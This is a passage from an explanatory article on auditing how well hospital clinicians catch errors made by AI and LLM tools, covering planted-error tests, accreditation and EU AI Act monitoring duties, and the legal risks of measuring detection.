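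The result also depends on which errors the hospital plants. In the pediatric discharge trial, clinicians removed 82% of unsupported statements but corrected only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. At those rates, a test with 25 errors of each kind would give a detection rate of about 54%, and one with 40 unsupported statements and 10 abbreviations would give 71%. Hospitals should report each kind separately and include omissions.

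Even a well-designed test probably overstates detection in daily work. Clinicians who know they are taking a test are likely to look harder, and planted errors are usually more common than real ones. At a more realistic error rate of 1%, a test would need 5,000 outputs to include 50 errors. The hospital can use the planted errors to compare detection across displays or kinds of error, and the sample of real cases to estimate how many errors clinicians miss.

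### What hospitals have to monitor

Accreditation bodies have so far asked for much less than this. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The two organizations advised hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor the quality of their tools, assess risks and bias, report safety events and train staff, but they set no detection rate for clinicians to meet. A hospital could follow the guidance by tracking a tool's accuracy without checking whether anyone catches the tool's mistakes.

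Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems in use, report serious incidents and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Those logs would make it easier to review which outputs clinicians accepted or rejected, but the Act doesn't require such a review.

Amoei and colleagues would go further and have hospitals name people who can pause a tool. Hospitals would also repeat the audit after any important software update or sign of danger. They would repeat it on samples from daily practice too, because clinicians may gradually start to defer to a tool even if the software stays the same. Reviewers would look closely at cases where the LLM gives a different answer when run again.

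Measuring detection can create legal risks. A hospital that learned its clinicians were missing 40% of a tool's errors, and changed nothing, would be hard to defend in court. American law protects some internal safety reviews from use in lawsuits, but the protection varies by state and generally doesn't cover the patient's own record. Some hospitals may prefer not to measure detection if they fear the results will be used against them.
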